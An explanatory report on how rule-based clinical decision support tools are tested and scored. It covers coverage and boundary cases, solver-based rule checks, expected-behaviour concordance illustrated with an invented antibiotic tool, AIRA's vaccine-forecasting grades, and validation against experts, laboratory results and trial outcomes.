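The hypertension tool ATHENA-HTN had 26 decision points and 3,120 possible output combinations. *Test Case Selection in Pre-Deployment Testing of Complex Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that 100 test cases covered all the major pathways through its logic but only 1% of the output combinations. That is about 31 combinations, so many of the 100 cases must have produced the same outputs as other cases. Testers could truthfully call this coverage complete or almost nil, so a coverage figure means little unless they say what they counted.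 Counting input combinations, as was done for the invented tool, would probably give an even lower figure. The invented tool's 36 input combinations lead to only five different outputs, and ATHENA-HTN must also have at least as many input combinations as output combinations, and probably has far more.

The 1% is more worrying if the rules affect one another. If the advice on one drug never depends on the advice on another, testing the advice on each drug separately may be enough. The planted fault in the order of the rules is an example of what can go wrong when rules interact.

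*A Mobile App for Hypertension Management Based on Clinical Practice Guidelines* describes seven test scenarios, which the developers chose so that each possible judgement at each decision point came up at least once. Three nurses with doctorates then wrote the expected recommendations. A few scenarios can cover every judgement because one patient passes through several decision points, but two judgements that cause an error when combined may never occur in the same scenario.

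*A Mobile Clinical Decision Support Tool for Pediatric Cardiovascular Risk-Reduction* (Furberg, Williams and colleagues, 2017) describes much more extensive boundary testing, for an app that applies a US guideline on preventing heart disease in children. The team wrote over 400 cases for single rules, with values at, below and above each limit, and over 70 realistic scenarios that combined several kinds of data. They also checked that each rule produced only its own recommendation. When modules shared a limit, the team repeated the boundary tests in each one, which makes sense because a programmer can get a limit right in one place and wrong in another.

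Boundaries can be unclear in the guideline itself. Furberg and colleagues found one age group from infancy to 3 years and another from 3 to 11, so a three-year-old belonged to both. Testers cannot write the expected behaviour for that child until someone decides which group applies.

The French prescribing tool ASTI was tested on a much larger set. Lamy and colleagues invented 202 patients and gave each one prescription for every treatment the guideline recommended and five for random treatments it did not recommend. The tool had to accept the recommended treatments and criticise the others. This made 2,392 test cases, and by the end of development the tool passed all of them.

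For five of their six sets of rules, the team also ran a nearly exhaustive check that treated the tool as a black box. They chose a few values for each patient attribute (for age, 14, 18, 35 and 75) and ran every combination. The C4.5 algorithm then condensed the results into a decision tree that reproduced every output, and the designers compared the tree with the guideline. With this method, nobody has to write an expected answer for each combination. On the invented tool, it would turn the 36 results back into something like the five rules, and the blank-field fault would appear as a branch from "pregnancy status missing" to a drug.

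The trees revealed errors that the 2,392 cases had not. One rule treated fibrates as less effective than statins for all disorders of blood lipids, although this is true only for high cholesterol. A physician then read the rules in ordinary language and found two more errors in the lipid rules. This review also led to three changes to the diabetes rules and three to the hypertension rules. The hypertension rules had not been checked with a tree because they had so many input combinations that the tree would have been too big to read.

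The developers had used the 2,392 cases while building the tool, which may be why the cases missed these errors. If a developer believes that fibrates are always weaker, both the rule and the test case are likely to reflect that belief. A modest review by someone who had not written the rules seems to have been more useful at that stage than another thousand cases from the same team would have been.

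### Writing the tests before the alert

Some teams write the test cases before anyone builds the tool. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* (Basit, Baldwin and colleagues, 2018) describes how a team did this at a hospital in Dallas. Their alert tells emergency nurses to check a stroke patient's swallowing before giving medicine by mouth, because the patient may be unable to swallow safely and a pill can end up in their lungs.

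The team first wrote its requirements as spreadsheet tables that clinicians could review. The tables set out which departments and staff should see the alert, what action triggers it, the logic, the options on the screen, and what happens after the nurse responds. A testing program then compared the tables with the alert's settings in the record system. Every test failed before the alert existed, as it should have, because a test that passes without the alert cannot be testing it.

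During the build, one test showed that an analyst had set the alert to stay silent for 2 hours instead of 24 after a nurse confirms that the patient can take medicine by mouth. With that setting, the alert would have interrupted nurses far too often. All 24 tests run in about a second, so the team can repeat them after every change.

These tests check the alert's settings without running invented patients through it. They can show that an analyst configured the alert as the tables require, but not that the record system applies the settings correctly. The tables can also be wrong. The alert passed its tests, but when the team ran it silently in the live system, it failed to fire for many patients who should have triggered it. The rule covered scheduled oral medicines but not those doctors order "as needed", which are common in emergency departments. The team corrected the test first and then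 the rule.

### Checking the rules without running cases

Some mistakes are visible in the rules themselves. In 1982 researchers at Stanford wrote a program that checked the expert system ONCOCIN for redundant, conflicting and missing rules. Preece writes that most people believe it was the first such tool, and defines four kinds of anomaly that later tools look for.

A rule is redundant if removing it would never change a conclusion. In the invented tool, a rule after rule 2 that made the tool abstain for pregnant patients with an allergy would be redundant. So would any rule after rule 5, because rule 5's "otherwise" covers all remaining patients. Rules are ambivalent if they can give incompatible conclusions for a possible patient. Without their fixed order, rules 2 and 4 would make the tool both abstain and recommend class B for a pregnant patient with an allergy. Rules are deficient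 if some possible patient gets no conclusion where there should be one, as would happen if someone deleted rule 5. Rules are circular if they depend on each other's conclusions, which can trap the tool in a loop.

Preece calls these anomalies rather than errors because some are harmless or intentional. For example, a rule writer might repeat a warning about pregnancy as a precaution. The checks also need some medical knowledge to be of much use. EVA, a checking tool from Lockheed, let users declare "male" and "pregnant" incompatible so that it could search for rules that might label the same patient as both.

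Newer checks use a solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. *Model Checking Clinical Decision Support Systems Using SMT* (Hekmatnejad, Simms and Fainekos, 2019) translated the conditions of seven published HL7 examples into formulas. One condition applies to patients aged at least 18 with no history of adverse reactions to ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug. To show that this condition can be met, the solver only has to find one possible patient who fits, such as a 40-year-old with no history of such a reaction.

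For one of the seven examples, the solver found no patient who could meet the rule's condition. The condition required an age of at most 18 and at least 50, so the rule could never fire. Its author had presumably meant ages 18 to 50 and reversed both comparisons. A tester writing one case per rule would have found the same problem, but the solver took only about 0.15 seconds. Hekmatnejad and colleagues point out that the HL7 format places no limits on age, so a rule that applied only to 300-year-olds would pass their check.

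A check can also cover the kind of evidence that a rule uses. In *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages*, Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues (2026) label each item of data in a tool for interpreting genetic variants, for example by whether it describes a single variant or a whole gene. If a rule declares that it uses variant-level evidence and someone edits it to use a gene-level measure, the check fails before the tool processes any data. Ordinary test cases could easily miss this mistake, because the wrong measure may give the right output for most variants.

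A solver can go further and prove that a property holds for all inputs. One such property is that the invented tool never recommends a drug for a patient whose record lists a pregnancy. For these patients, the tool abstains under rule 1 if the filtration rate or allergy status is missing, and under rule 2 otherwise, so the property holds for every filtration rate, including untested ones. A solver proves this by searching for a counterexample, a pregnant patient who gets a drug, and finding none. If rule 4 came before rule 2, it would find a pregnant patient with an allergy to class A, and the tester could add that patient to the test cases.

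The proof covers the rules as written, but a programmer can still implement them wrongly. Rahmaniheris, Jiang and Sha (2016), in *Model-Driven Design of Clinical Guidance Systems*, try to prevent such errors in a system that guides staff through a cardiac arrest. They build a model of the system, state the clinical and safety requirements as logical formulas, and use a program called UPPAAL to verify that the model meets them. They then generate the software automatically from the verified model, so no programmer has to interpret it. This approach still depends on the code generator working correctly and the requirements being right.

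*Checking the Quality of Clinical Guidelines using Automated Reasoning Tools* (2008) gives a medical example of a more ambitious proof, about patients' bodies and not only a tool's outputs. It proves that if doctors follow a guideline for type 2 diabetes, every patient's blood glucose eventually goes down. The proof relies on assumptions about how the drugs act in the body, and its conclusion may not hold if those assumptions are wrong. The property is also weaker than what a doctor would want, because it allows blood glucose to fall too low (hypoglycaemia), which is a risk for patients who follow the guideline, according to the paper.

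### Generating test cases automatically

Writing test cases by hand takes a lot of time. *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments* describes it as technically feasible for software to use the logic of a set of rules to generate all the cases needed to verify them. This is clearly true for the inputs, since a short program could list the 36 combinations for the invented tool. The expected answers are harder to generate, because a separate program has to work them out from the written rules.

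*PatientFlowSynth* (2026) generates charts to test AI agents that search health records. Its software makes 32 versions of the chart for each of 225 simulated patients, 7,200 charts in all, covering every combination of four states of the main item, four states of a related item, and the presence or absence of a distracting entry. Because the versions of a patient's chart are matched, a tester can see which change altered an agent's answer.

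Language models can also write test cases. Isaku and Laaber had four models generate the tests for the Norwegian rules. They compared the two implementations with each other so that they didn't have to rely on the models' answers. Another project at the same registry, described in *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024), adapted EvoMaster, an existing test generator for web services, to reduce manual testing.

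*RetiJev* (2026) relies more on a language model, which extracts clinical rules from articles on eye disease, describes related patients who differ in a condition that matters to the decision, and proposes the answers. These contrasting patients test whether the system responds correctly to a difference in written findings, just as filtration rates of 29 and 30 test whether it applies a numerical cutoff correctly. But if the model misreads an article when extracting a rule, the error will probably appear in both the patient description and the proposed answer. Someone using this method for conformance testing should therefore check the extracted rules against the articles before relying on any of the cases.

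Random tests can find crashes in a drug-dosing tool even when nobody knows the right dose. *System Architecture and Operational Principles for a Configurable Clinical Decision Support System* describes a program, written by the developers of one such tool, that starts with a valid invented patient and introduces errors, such as an impossible date or a missing unit of measurement. The program exposed several faults in how the tool read malformed input, and the developers fixed them. A tool that guessed the missing unit and calculated a dose from it would not crash, so the developers also log the tool's behaviour and examine it afterwards.

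## How expected-behaviour concordance is defined and read

Running a set of test cases produces a list of matches and mismatches, which testers often condense into one percentage. Gárate and colleagues call this percentage expected-behaviour concordance. It is the main measure in their framework for tools that recommend an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the infection. The formula is:

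expected-behaviour concordance = cases in which the output matches the expected behaviour ÷ all cases

A tool that matches 45 of 50 cases therefore scores 90%.

A tool that follows the framework either recommends a class of antibiotic or abstains. It first checks that the patient's data are complete and consistent. Clinical rules then identify possible classes, and further rules can veto them, for instance when a drug that acts on fewer kinds of bacteria would be enough. For each output, testers first check whether the tool recommended or abstained as expected. If the case calls for a recommendation, they also check whether the rules permit the class the tool chose.

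The test cases are synthetic, and each one exercises a single mechanism, such as a missing input or a veto, so a mismatch points to a particular rule. The set is fixed and has a version number, and a script runs every case in the same way, so two teams that test the same version of a tool should get the same score. But single-mechanism cases can miss a fault that appears only when mechanisms interact, such as the wrong order of rules 2 and 4 in the invented antibiotic tool, and the faulty tool would then score 100%.

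Gárate and colleagues define the measure but report no score for any tool, so this section uses the invented tool's 36 combinations of inputs to show how the score behaves.

### Abstention as a correct output

An abstention counts as a match when the expected behaviour is to abstain, as it is in 32 of the 36 combinations. In the other four, the patient should get a drug. If a tester counted every abstention as a failure, a perfect version of the tool would score 4/36 (11%), and its developers could raise the score by making it recommend drugs to pregnant patients.

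Gárate and colleagues require the tool to give one of five reasons when it abstains. The examples in this table are invented:

| Reason | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | Required data are absent or incomplete | The record has no filtration rate |
| Unknown or unquantified risk | The rules cannot assess one of the patient's risk factors | The patient takes a new drug that the rules do not cover |
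| Conflicting signals | The data trigger incompatible rules | One rule calls for a broader antibiotic and another forbids it |
| Explicit exclusion | The patient belongs to a group that the tool is not meant for | The patient is pregnant |
| Conservative ambiguity | Uncertainty remains even though nothing forbids a recommendation | The allergy status is "suspected" |

The framework treats these reasons as non-overlapping, but a patient can fit two of them. For example, a pregnant patient with no filtration rate on record is missing an input and also belongs to an excluded group. The specification needs to rank the reasons, as the invented tool's numbered rules do, so that it is clear which one the tool should give.

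Conservative ambiguity is the hardest of the five to test. A deterministic tool always gives the same output for the same input, so it can abstain because of remaining uncertainty only if someone has written down which inputs count as uncertain. Until that is done, a tester cannot specify the expected behaviour.

The reason for abstaining does not affect the concordance score. Gárate and colleagues report separately how often the tool gives each reason. They also report the recommendation rate, the share of cases in which the tool gives a recommendation. They call this "recommendation coverage" and break it down by type of case. They also propose inspecting the recommendations for unjustified use of broad antibiotics and rerunning the whole set to confirm that the outputs stay the same.

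Counting how often the tool gives each reason can reveal a fault that the concordance score misses. For example, swapping rules 2 and 3 of the invented tool leaves concordance at 36/36, but it changes the reasons for abstaining. The correct tool abstains six times because of pregnancy and twice because of kidney function, while the faulty one abstains four times for each reason. Two wrong reasons can cancel out in the totals, so it is safer to compare the reason in each case.

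### Scores for faulty versions of the tool

The table gives the scores of the correct tool and four faulty versions on all 36 combinations:

| Version of the tool | Recommends or abstains as expected | Also gives the right class | Recommendation rate | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36/36 | 36/36 (100%) | 4/36 | Nothing |
| Always abstains | 32/36 | 32/36 (89%) | 0/36 | Four patients who should get a drug get no recommendation |
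| Rule 3 applies at "30 or below" | 34/36 | 34/36 (94%) | 2/36 | Two patients with a rate of exactly 30 get no recommendation |
| Ignores the allergy | 36/36 | 34/36 (94%) | 4/36 | Two allergic patients get class A |
| Treats a blank pregnancy field as "not pregnant" | 32/36 | 32/36 (89%) | 8/36 | Four patients who may be pregnant get a drug |

A tool that always abstains scores 89% despite being useless, because abstention is the right output in most of the cases. Prescribing alerts have the same problem, since most orders should not trigger one. If 980 of 1,000 test orders need no alert, an alert that never fires scores 98%. Publishing the score that a do-nothing tool would get on the same cases helps readers see how much of a high score comes from the choice of cases.

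The two versions that score 94% differ greatly in how much harm they could do. The version with the wrong threshold gives no advice on two patients, so their doctors have to decide without it. The version that ignores the allergy recommends class A to patients whose records list an allergy to it, and some of them could have a serious reaction.

The allergy fault also shows why the second step of the comparison matters. This version of the tool recommends a drug exactly when it should, so its recommendation rate is normal and it scores 100% if the tester checks only whether it recommended or abstained. Only a comparison of the drug classes reveals the fault. The framework does not specify a denominator for this step, so a developer could truthfully report either that the tool gives the right output in 34 of all 36 cases (94%) or that it gives the right class in two of the four cases that call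 for a drug (50%).

The choice of cases can change the score just as much. If the tester leaves out the value 30 and uses only "missing", "below 30" and "above 30" for the filtration rate, 27 combinations remain, and the version with the wrong threshold scores 27/27.

Adding easy cases also raises the score. Suppose the tester keeps the 36 combinations and adds 64 non-pregnant patients with complete records, healthy kidneys and no allergy. Both versions that scored 34/36 handle all 64 correctly, so each now scores 98/100. Each version still has the same fault and still gives the wrong output for the same two patients.

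### Why the score is not an error rate

Testers choose cases to test the rules, not to represent the patients who come to the clinic, so 94% concordance does not mean that the tool will be wrong for 6% of patients.

Suppose a clinic uses the invented tool for 1,000 patients, all with complete records and filtration rates of at least 30, and none pregnant. One hundred have a recorded allergy to class A, and two have a rate of exactly 30. The version that ignores allergies gives the wrong output for 100 patients (10%), and the version with the wrong threshold gives it for two (0.2%). The tool that always abstains scored only five percentage points lower than these two, but it gives the wrong output for all 1,000.

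Adding a confidence interval does not solve this problem. Such an interval describes how far a result from a random sample may be from the true rate in the population. The 36 combinations are not a random sample, because the tester listed every combination of the chosen categories. Similarly, in *Implementing Taiwan National Health Insurance Quality Indicators as Clinical Quality Language*, Chen, Pei and colleagues (2026) compared two programs on 20 measures of healthcare quality. They rightly reported the agreement as a proportion without a confidence interval, because the 20 were all the measures they could calculate from their data.

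Even a perfect result on 36 randomly chosen patients would be weak evidence of a low error rate. If the tool were wrong for 8% of patients, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.92³⁶) of getting all 36 right. By the usual 95% standard, the result would therefore be compatible with an error rate of up to about 8%. Lowering this limit to 1% would require about 300 random patients without a failure.

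Testing with randomly selected patients is also an inefficient way to find faults in rules. In the clinic above, two patients in 1,000 have a filtration rate of exactly 30, so a random sample of 36 would have about a 7% chance of including one. A tester who knows the rules can write that case directly. It therefore makes sense to use hand-written cases to look for faults and random ones to estimate how often patients get a wrong output, and to keep the two results separate.

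### Reporting results and investigating mismatches

Breaking down the invented tool's scores by rule makes them much more informative. The version that ignores the allergy fails both cases for rule 4 and passes every case for rules 1, 2, 3 and 5. The version with the wrong threshold fails one of the two cases for rule 4 and one of the two for rule 5. A programmer could guess the first fault from this breakdown alone, and would find the second after noticing that both failed cases have a rate of 30.

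Results should also be reported separately for each expected output. The tool that always abstains scores 89% overall because it matches all 32 cases that call for abstention, but it matches none of the four that call for a drug.

Clinicians should judge how severe each kind of mismatch is before anyone sees the results. For the invented tool, they might decide that the worst is recommending a drug that is unsafe according to the patient's record, followed by recommending a drug when the patient's data are incomplete, and then abstaining when the rules call for a drug. The team could then refuse to release any version with a mismatch of the worst kind, whatever its overall score. The team could also weight the score by severity, but many easy cases could still hide a dangerous failure.

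Someone also has to investigate each mismatch, because many may come from the test cases or the specification, as they did in the ATHENA hypertension project. A score calculated before this investigation may understate how well the tool follows its rules.

After the investigation, a final score of 100% may show only that the team finished its repairs, because developers usually repair the tool and rerun the same cases until they all pass. Chen and colleagues report that their tests exposed a missing rule, which they added before reaching full agreement. A reader would learn much more from the first score, the final score and a list of the changes in between than from the final score alone. The list should include any changes to the expected answers, since correcting an answer can raise the score without any change to the tool.

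### How AIRA scores vaccine forecasting engines

The largest routine use of this kind of scoring is probably the quarterly testing of vaccine forecasting engines in US registries. AIRA's *M&I Content Areas* outlines the method. AIRA's software sends a registry a message with a test patient's vaccination history, then queries the registry and reads the evaluation and forecast in the reply.

FITS, a tool from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), stores the cases and compares the replies with the expected results. In the NIST presentation *Improving Clinical Decision Support Systems by means of Tools and Testing*, Tamri explains that the CDC's spreadsheet of cases was hard to use because it had 772 rows and 59 columns, updating it was prone to error, and running the cases required extra software.

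AIRA's *Measures and Tests for IIS Validation* (2025) lists three outputs that a registry can return. The evaluation status shows whether a past dose counts. The earliest date is when the patient could receive the next dose, for example if they may not come back later. The recommended date is when they should receive it. For each output, one measure records whether the registry returns it, and three more record its accuracy, one each for children up to 6, ages 7 to 18 and adults, which makes 12 measures.

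The evaluation status helps a tester find the cause of a wrong date. Suppose an engine ignores the four-day grace period and wrongly recommends repeating a first MMR dose. A tester who gets only dates from the registry has to work out why the date is wrong, but the evaluation status shows that the engine rejected the first dose.

For each accuracy measure, AIRA turns the share of matching cases into one of three grades. AIRA's *Clinical Decision Support Assessment Measure Thresholds* (2018) set the original limits, which applied from January 2019. Under those limits, a registry "meets" a measure if it passes at least 90% of the cases, "deviates" if it passes 65% to 89%, and "does not meet" it if it passes less than 65%. AIRA expected to raise the two limits to 95% and 75% within one to two years. It raised the lower limit to 80% in early 2021.

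AIRA accepted less than 100% because there were hundreds of cases and registries had calculated dates in slightly different ways. That is reasonable for a programme meant to improve registries gradually. But a registry could meet a measure under the original limits while failing one case in ten, and the grade does not show whether the failures are serious. Under the same limits, the invented tool that ignores allergies would earn "meets" with 94%, and the one that always abstains would earn "deviates".

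A second threshold partly addresses this problem. A registry's grade drops by one level if it passes fewer than 65% of the cases for any vaccine family with at least 10 cases. Suppose a measure has 200 cases, 20 of them for one family, and a registry fails 10 of those 20 but passes everything else. Its overall score is 190/200 (95%), but it passes only 50% of the cases for that family, so its grade falls from "meets" to "deviates". If the family had only nine cases and the registry failed all of them, it would score 191/200 overall and still get "meets", because the family is too small for the threshold to apply.

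### The rise from 39% to 79%

According to AIRA's *Clinical Decision Support Assessment Aggregate Report* (2026), registries met 39% of measures in the second quarter of 2019 and 79% in the first quarter of 2026. The latest round covered 58 of the 61 registries in the programme. All 58 returned a recommended date, 57 returned an earliest date and 48 returned an evaluation status. (These counts come from the report's table. Its text gives 53 for the recommended date and in one place 46 for the evaluation status.)

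The 79% is the share of measures on which registries reached the pass mark, not the share of cases that engines handled correctly. An engine that goes from 89% to 90% of cases correct can move a measure from "deviates" to "meets", but an improvement from 30% to 60% does not change the total.

The denominator matters here too. AIRA's *Clinical Decision Support Assessment Aggregate Report* (2025) gives 72% for the second quarter of 2025 and publishes the counts for each measure. The counts reproduce this figure, with 297 of 414 measures met, if they include only the nine accuracy measures and, for each output, only the registries that returned it. Twenty of the 53 registries did not return an evaluation status that quarter, so the 414 excludes those results. Counting every missing output as a measure not met gives 297 of 477, or 62%.

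A stricter standard requires a registry to meet all eight measures for the earliest and recommended dates. AIRA's *Clinical Decision Support Validation* (2026) reports that 32 of the 58 registries (55%) did so in the first quarter of 2026. The other 26, including California, Florida and Texas, failed at least one measure.

The trend is hard to interpret because the test changes. AIRA modifies the cases every quarter to follow the federal vaccine recommendations, and warns that a change in results between quarters may come from changes in the recommendations rather than in the engines. Suppose an engine passes 92 of 100 cases. The recommendations then change, so that five of the cases it passed now require a different date. The engine still gives the old dates, so it passes 87 cases. Under the original limits, its grade falls from "meets" to "deviates" even though the software has not changed.

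The set of tested registries has also changed, growing from 53 in the second quarter of 2025 to 58 in early 2026. In 2025 a registry had to process a test record within 60 seconds to be eligible, while the 2026 report allows 48 hours. The longer limit may have let in some slower registries, and newcomers can raise or lower the average even if the other registries' engines haven't changed.

NIST's *FITS* gives similar figures, a rise from 47% in 2019 to 73% in 2024. NIST describes these as percentages of forecasting engines that align with the CDC's cases, although the accompanying chart shows AIRA's results for measures. The 2019 figure may differ from AIRA's 39% because NIST used a later quarter of that year. NIST also notes that the numbers of test cases and participating registries kept growing.

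Following the same registries over time removes the effect of newcomers. AIRA's *Clinical Decision Support Validation* (2021) lists 41 registries tested against the same eight measures, and AIRA tested all 41 again in 2026. Twenty met the standard in 2021 and 19 did in 2026. Alaska, Louisiana, Nebraska and Palau met it only in 2026, while Rhode Island, Tennessee, Utah, Washington and Wyoming met it only in 2021. Of the 17 registries that AIRA tested in 2026 but not in 2021, 13 met the standard. The newcomers therefore account for the whole rise in the pass rate, from 49% to 55%.

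The older engines may still have improved. The recommendations changed, so an engine may have needed a lot of work just to keep its grade, and a registry can improve on seven measures and still fail the eighth. The rise from 39% to 79% is large enough that some of it probably reflects better engines. But the lists give little evidence that the typical registry from 2021 has moved much closer to passing every measure.

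The fall in downgrades should also be interpreted with care. AIRA lowered 22% of grades in 2019 because of poor results on one vaccine family, compared with 14% in 2020, 2% in 2021 and 2% in early 2026. Most of the drop came when AIRA raised the lower limit for "deviates" from 65% to 80%. AIRA explains that most registries with a weak vaccine family now get "does not meet" on their overall score, which is already the lowest grade. Weak families still seem to be common, as AIRA's recommendations mention many registries with one or two that lower their results.

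Some failures have little to do with the forecasting rules. A registry's software may treat two separate vaccinations in a test case as duplicate records of the same dose and merge them. When AIRA discovers such cases, it leaves them unmeasured. The accuracy measures also use the CDC's expected values, so a registry that has adopted the medical societies' competing recommendations could do exactly what its owners specified and still fail a case.

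A vendor could separate the effects of new software and new cases by running the old and new versions of its engine on both the old and new sets of cases. If only the new cases lower the score, the recommendations have changed. If the new version does worse on the old cases, either it has a fault or it correctly follows a changed recommendation, and the individual mismatches will show which.

### Other results called "concordance"

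Researchers also use "concordance" for agreement between a tool and clinicians. *Verification & Validation of the Knowledge Base for the Hypertension Management CDSS*, by Kim, Kim and colleagues, reports this kind of result alongside a conformance test of the same tool, LIGHT. LIGHT recommends drugs for high blood pressure in Korea and has 256 rules that come from a US guideline.

For the conformance test, the team used data from 201 real patients to work out what the tool should recommend according to its encoded rules. The tool's outputs matched these expected recommendations exactly, so the expected-behaviour concordance was 100%, with the encoded rules as the specification.

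Two physicians who had not helped build LIGHT then studied the written rules and the guideline and chose drugs for the same patients. Kim and colleagues report concordance of 85% for "compelling indications", conditions that call for a particular type of drug, and 100% for "absolute contraindications", conditions that rule one out. The 85% covers decisions to add, continue or increase a drug. The tool's choices matched 137 of 161 such decisions by one physician and 149 of 175 by the other.

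The 100% is based on very little data. The tables imply that it covers only the drugs that the physicians decided to stop, which were three for one physician and one for the other. It therefore leaves out drugs that the tool considered contraindicated but a physician added, continued or increased, which was one type of discrepancy in the study. The researchers found that a physician had failed to recognise a contraindication, and gave the physician feedback. In such a case, lower agreement with the physician counts in the tool's favour.

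The comparison with physicians also showed that the tool was missing a rule. The written document included a rule linking angina with one type of calcium channel blocker, a blood pressure drug, but nobody had encoded it. The 201 matching cases had not revealed the omission because the team took the expected answers from the same encoded rules. If the team had used the written document instead, the conformance test could have found the omission, provided that one of the patients had angina.

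Agreement with answers that the developers wrote themselves can also look like stronger evidence than it is. Chen and colleagues programmed 39 quality measures for Taiwan's National Health Insurance, such as the share of outpatient visits with an antibiotic prescription, or the number of days a patient had overlapping prescriptions from different institutions. These measures assess care rather than advise on individual patients, but the same kind of test works for their rules. The team invented 1,473 patients and specified the correct results in advance. The software matched those results for all 39 measures.

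However, the team had adapted some of the official definitions. Two measures count visits in their denominators where the official ones do not, some groups of drugs are broader, and some exclusions are incomplete. The expected answers follow the adapted definitions, so the 39/39 result shows that the software does what the team intended. Chen and colleagues call this "internal computational verification" and leave checking the rules against the official definitions to a later phase, with review by outside experts.

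They also wrote a second program and ran both on the records of 88 real patients. The two programs produced identical totals for all 20 measures that the data allowed. Equal totals can still hide errors that cancel out, for example if one program counts a day too many for one patient and a day too few for another. Both programs use the adapted definitions, so a misreading of the official rules would affect them equally.

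The framework of Gárate and colleagues could have the same problem, because it requires testers to set the expected behaviour in advance but does not require anyone outside the development team to write or check it.

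## What testing clinical accuracy and patient outcomes shows

Conformance tests leave open whether a tool's advice is good for patients. Researchers use four kinds of evidence to find out, each with its own reference standard, meaning whatever the study treats as the right answer or the result that matters:

| Evidence | Reference standard | Usual study design | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
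| Agreement with experts | The judgement of clinicians | Clinicians review the tool's advice, or answer the same cases themselves | Experts make mistakes, and may share the ones in the rules |
| Agreement with a confirmed diagnosis | A test or later finding that settles what the patient had | Researchers compare the tool's output with the result for each patient | Patients with a confirmed diagnosis may differ from the rest |
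| Change in what clinicians do | The care that a guideline recommends | A trial, or a comparison of care before and after a hospital installs the tool | The recommended care may not help |
| Change in patients' health | Deaths, complications or recovery | A trial that assigns patients or clinics at random | An average can hide harm to a few patients, and may not hold elsewhere |

Studies of what clinicians do fall between tests of clinical accuracy and outcome-based validation. A tool that advises clinicians can help patients only if it changes the clinicians' decisions and the new decisions are better. Researchers have linked scores on one test of hospital prescribing systems to rates of drug harm, but measuring the effect on patients usually requires a separate study.

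### Agreement with experts

The developers of Exandra, the diabetes tool based on Canadian guidelines, asked outside experts to judge its advice. *Analytical validation of Exandra* describes a program that generated patients from random but medically plausible combinations of clinical details. Exandra produced recommendations for each patient. Two of the developers' own medical experts reviewed 950 such cases, and the team corrected the tool and repeated the review until the experts found no errors.

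For the outside review, the developers generated 1,000 new cases and deliberately made the recommendations wrong in 50 of them. Diabetes Canada appointed 18 reviewers, who did not know which cases had been altered. Each reviewer judged whether the recommendations in 50 or 100 cases from one field, such as blood pressure, were consistent with the guidelines.

The reviewers agreed with 556 of the 950 unaltered cases (58.5%), disagreed with 259 and were unsure about 135. The developers then demonstrated the full tool and interviewed the reviewers about every unaltered case they had not accepted. Afterwards the reviewers agreed with 894 cases, disagreed with 42 and were unsure about 10, with four answers missing. The paper reports this as a precision of 95.5%, excluding the unsure answers. The same calculation gives 68% (556/815) before the interviews.

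Part of this increase is legitimate, because some reviewers had misread a simplified display, and others had objected to the absence of a treatment that the full tool would have listed elsewhere, since each case covered only one field. But nobody went back over the cases that reviewers had accepted, so the interviews could hardly lower the score. The developers also left the altered cases out of the interviews. Reviewers had already accepted six of those 50 (12%), and it is impossible to know how many more they would have accepted after a similar conversation. The true score probably lies between 58.5% and 95.5%. Several of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the tool, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

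The overall figure was 95.5%, but the developers had aimed for at least 90% in every field and reached only 87.1% for anti-clotting drugs. Only one reviewer judged each case, so the study cannot show how often two experts would have agreed. The patients were random combinations of details, so the 95.5% was not measured on real patients.

Some reviewers rejected advice because they knew of newer evidence, and the interviewers referred them back to the cited guidelines. To that extent, the study tested whether the developers had translated the guidelines correctly, not whether the advice was best for patients. It also exposed one weakness in the guidelines, which group metabolic decompensation (a dangerous disturbance of the body's chemistry) with high blood sugar that causes symptoms. After discussing this with the experts, the developers changed the tool to recommend insulin without metformin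 for decompensation.

The physician who checked the ATHENA hypertension tool also made mistakes unrelated to its rules. Goldstein (2008), in *Evaluating Clinical Decision Support Systems From Initial Design to Post-Deployment*, reports eight further discrepancies, which arose because the physician misunderstood prescription instructions written in pharmacists' shorthand.

The physician's comments did improve the tool. For example, the physician pointed out that sotalol, which belongs to a family of blood pressure drugs, also treats irregular heart rhythms, so the developers changed its category in the tool.

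### Agreement with a confirmed diagnosis

A laboratory result can be a firmer reference standard than an expert's opinion. Doctors usually have to choose an antibiotic before they know which organism is causing an infection. If the laboratory later identifies the organism, researchers can check whether the drug the system recommended works against it.

This check is only possible for patients whose organism the laboratory identifies. If other patients tend to have milder or different infections, the tool's accuracy in the confirmed cases will not apply to them. A bad policy can also produce a high score. A tool that recommended the most powerful antibiotics for everyone would cover nearly every organism, but it would also encourage resistance and expose many patients to drugs they did not need.

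*Impact of clinical decision support software on empirical antibiotic prescribing* (Hatton, Quarton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies of hospital software that helps doctors choose an antibiotic before the infecting organism is known. Most of the tools used rules drawn from medical knowledge and guidelines. The studies measured what doctors prescribed, not only what the software recommended. After hospitals introduced the software, the odds that a prescription followed the guidelines were 1.75 times as high as before (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 2.43). The odds that it covered the organism were 1.26 times as high, but the interval of 0.97 to 1.63 includes 1, which would mean no change.

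These two results come from different groups of studies, so they do not prove that following the guidelines fails to improve coverage. Unchanged coverage could be a success if doctors achieved it with less powerful drugs. Hatton and colleagues found consistent reductions in the use of broad-spectrum antibiotics, which act on many kinds of bacteria. The best evidence came from two large randomised trials, in which prescribing of these drugs fell by 28% for pneumonia and 17% for urinary infections.

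### Changes in what clinicians do

The newest systematic review, *Digital patient safety interventions in primary care* (Tsang, Planner and colleagues, 2026), covers 74 randomised trials, 59 of which used decision support. Not all of the tools were rule-based. Many trials combined decision support with other measures, such as reports that show clinicians how their prescribing compares with a standard.

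Tsang and colleagues report effects as odds ratios, where a number above 1 is an improvement. For safe prescribing, the odds ratio was 1.46 across all the interventions and 1.21 for decision support alone (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 1.30). If half of patients would have received the right care anyway, an odds ratio of 1.21 raises that share to about 55%. Decision support alone had a larger effect on other kinds of care, such as ordering timely tests, with an odds ratio of 1.70. Both estimates may be somewhat too high, because the results had a pattern that often appears when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

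An older review of trials in hospitals and clinics, *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020), found similar results. Decision support raised the share of patients receiving the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points on average, but the effects varied a lot. In the most successful quarter of trials, the improvement ranged from 10 to 62 points, and Kwan and colleagues could not identify which features of the tools or studies explained most of the variation.

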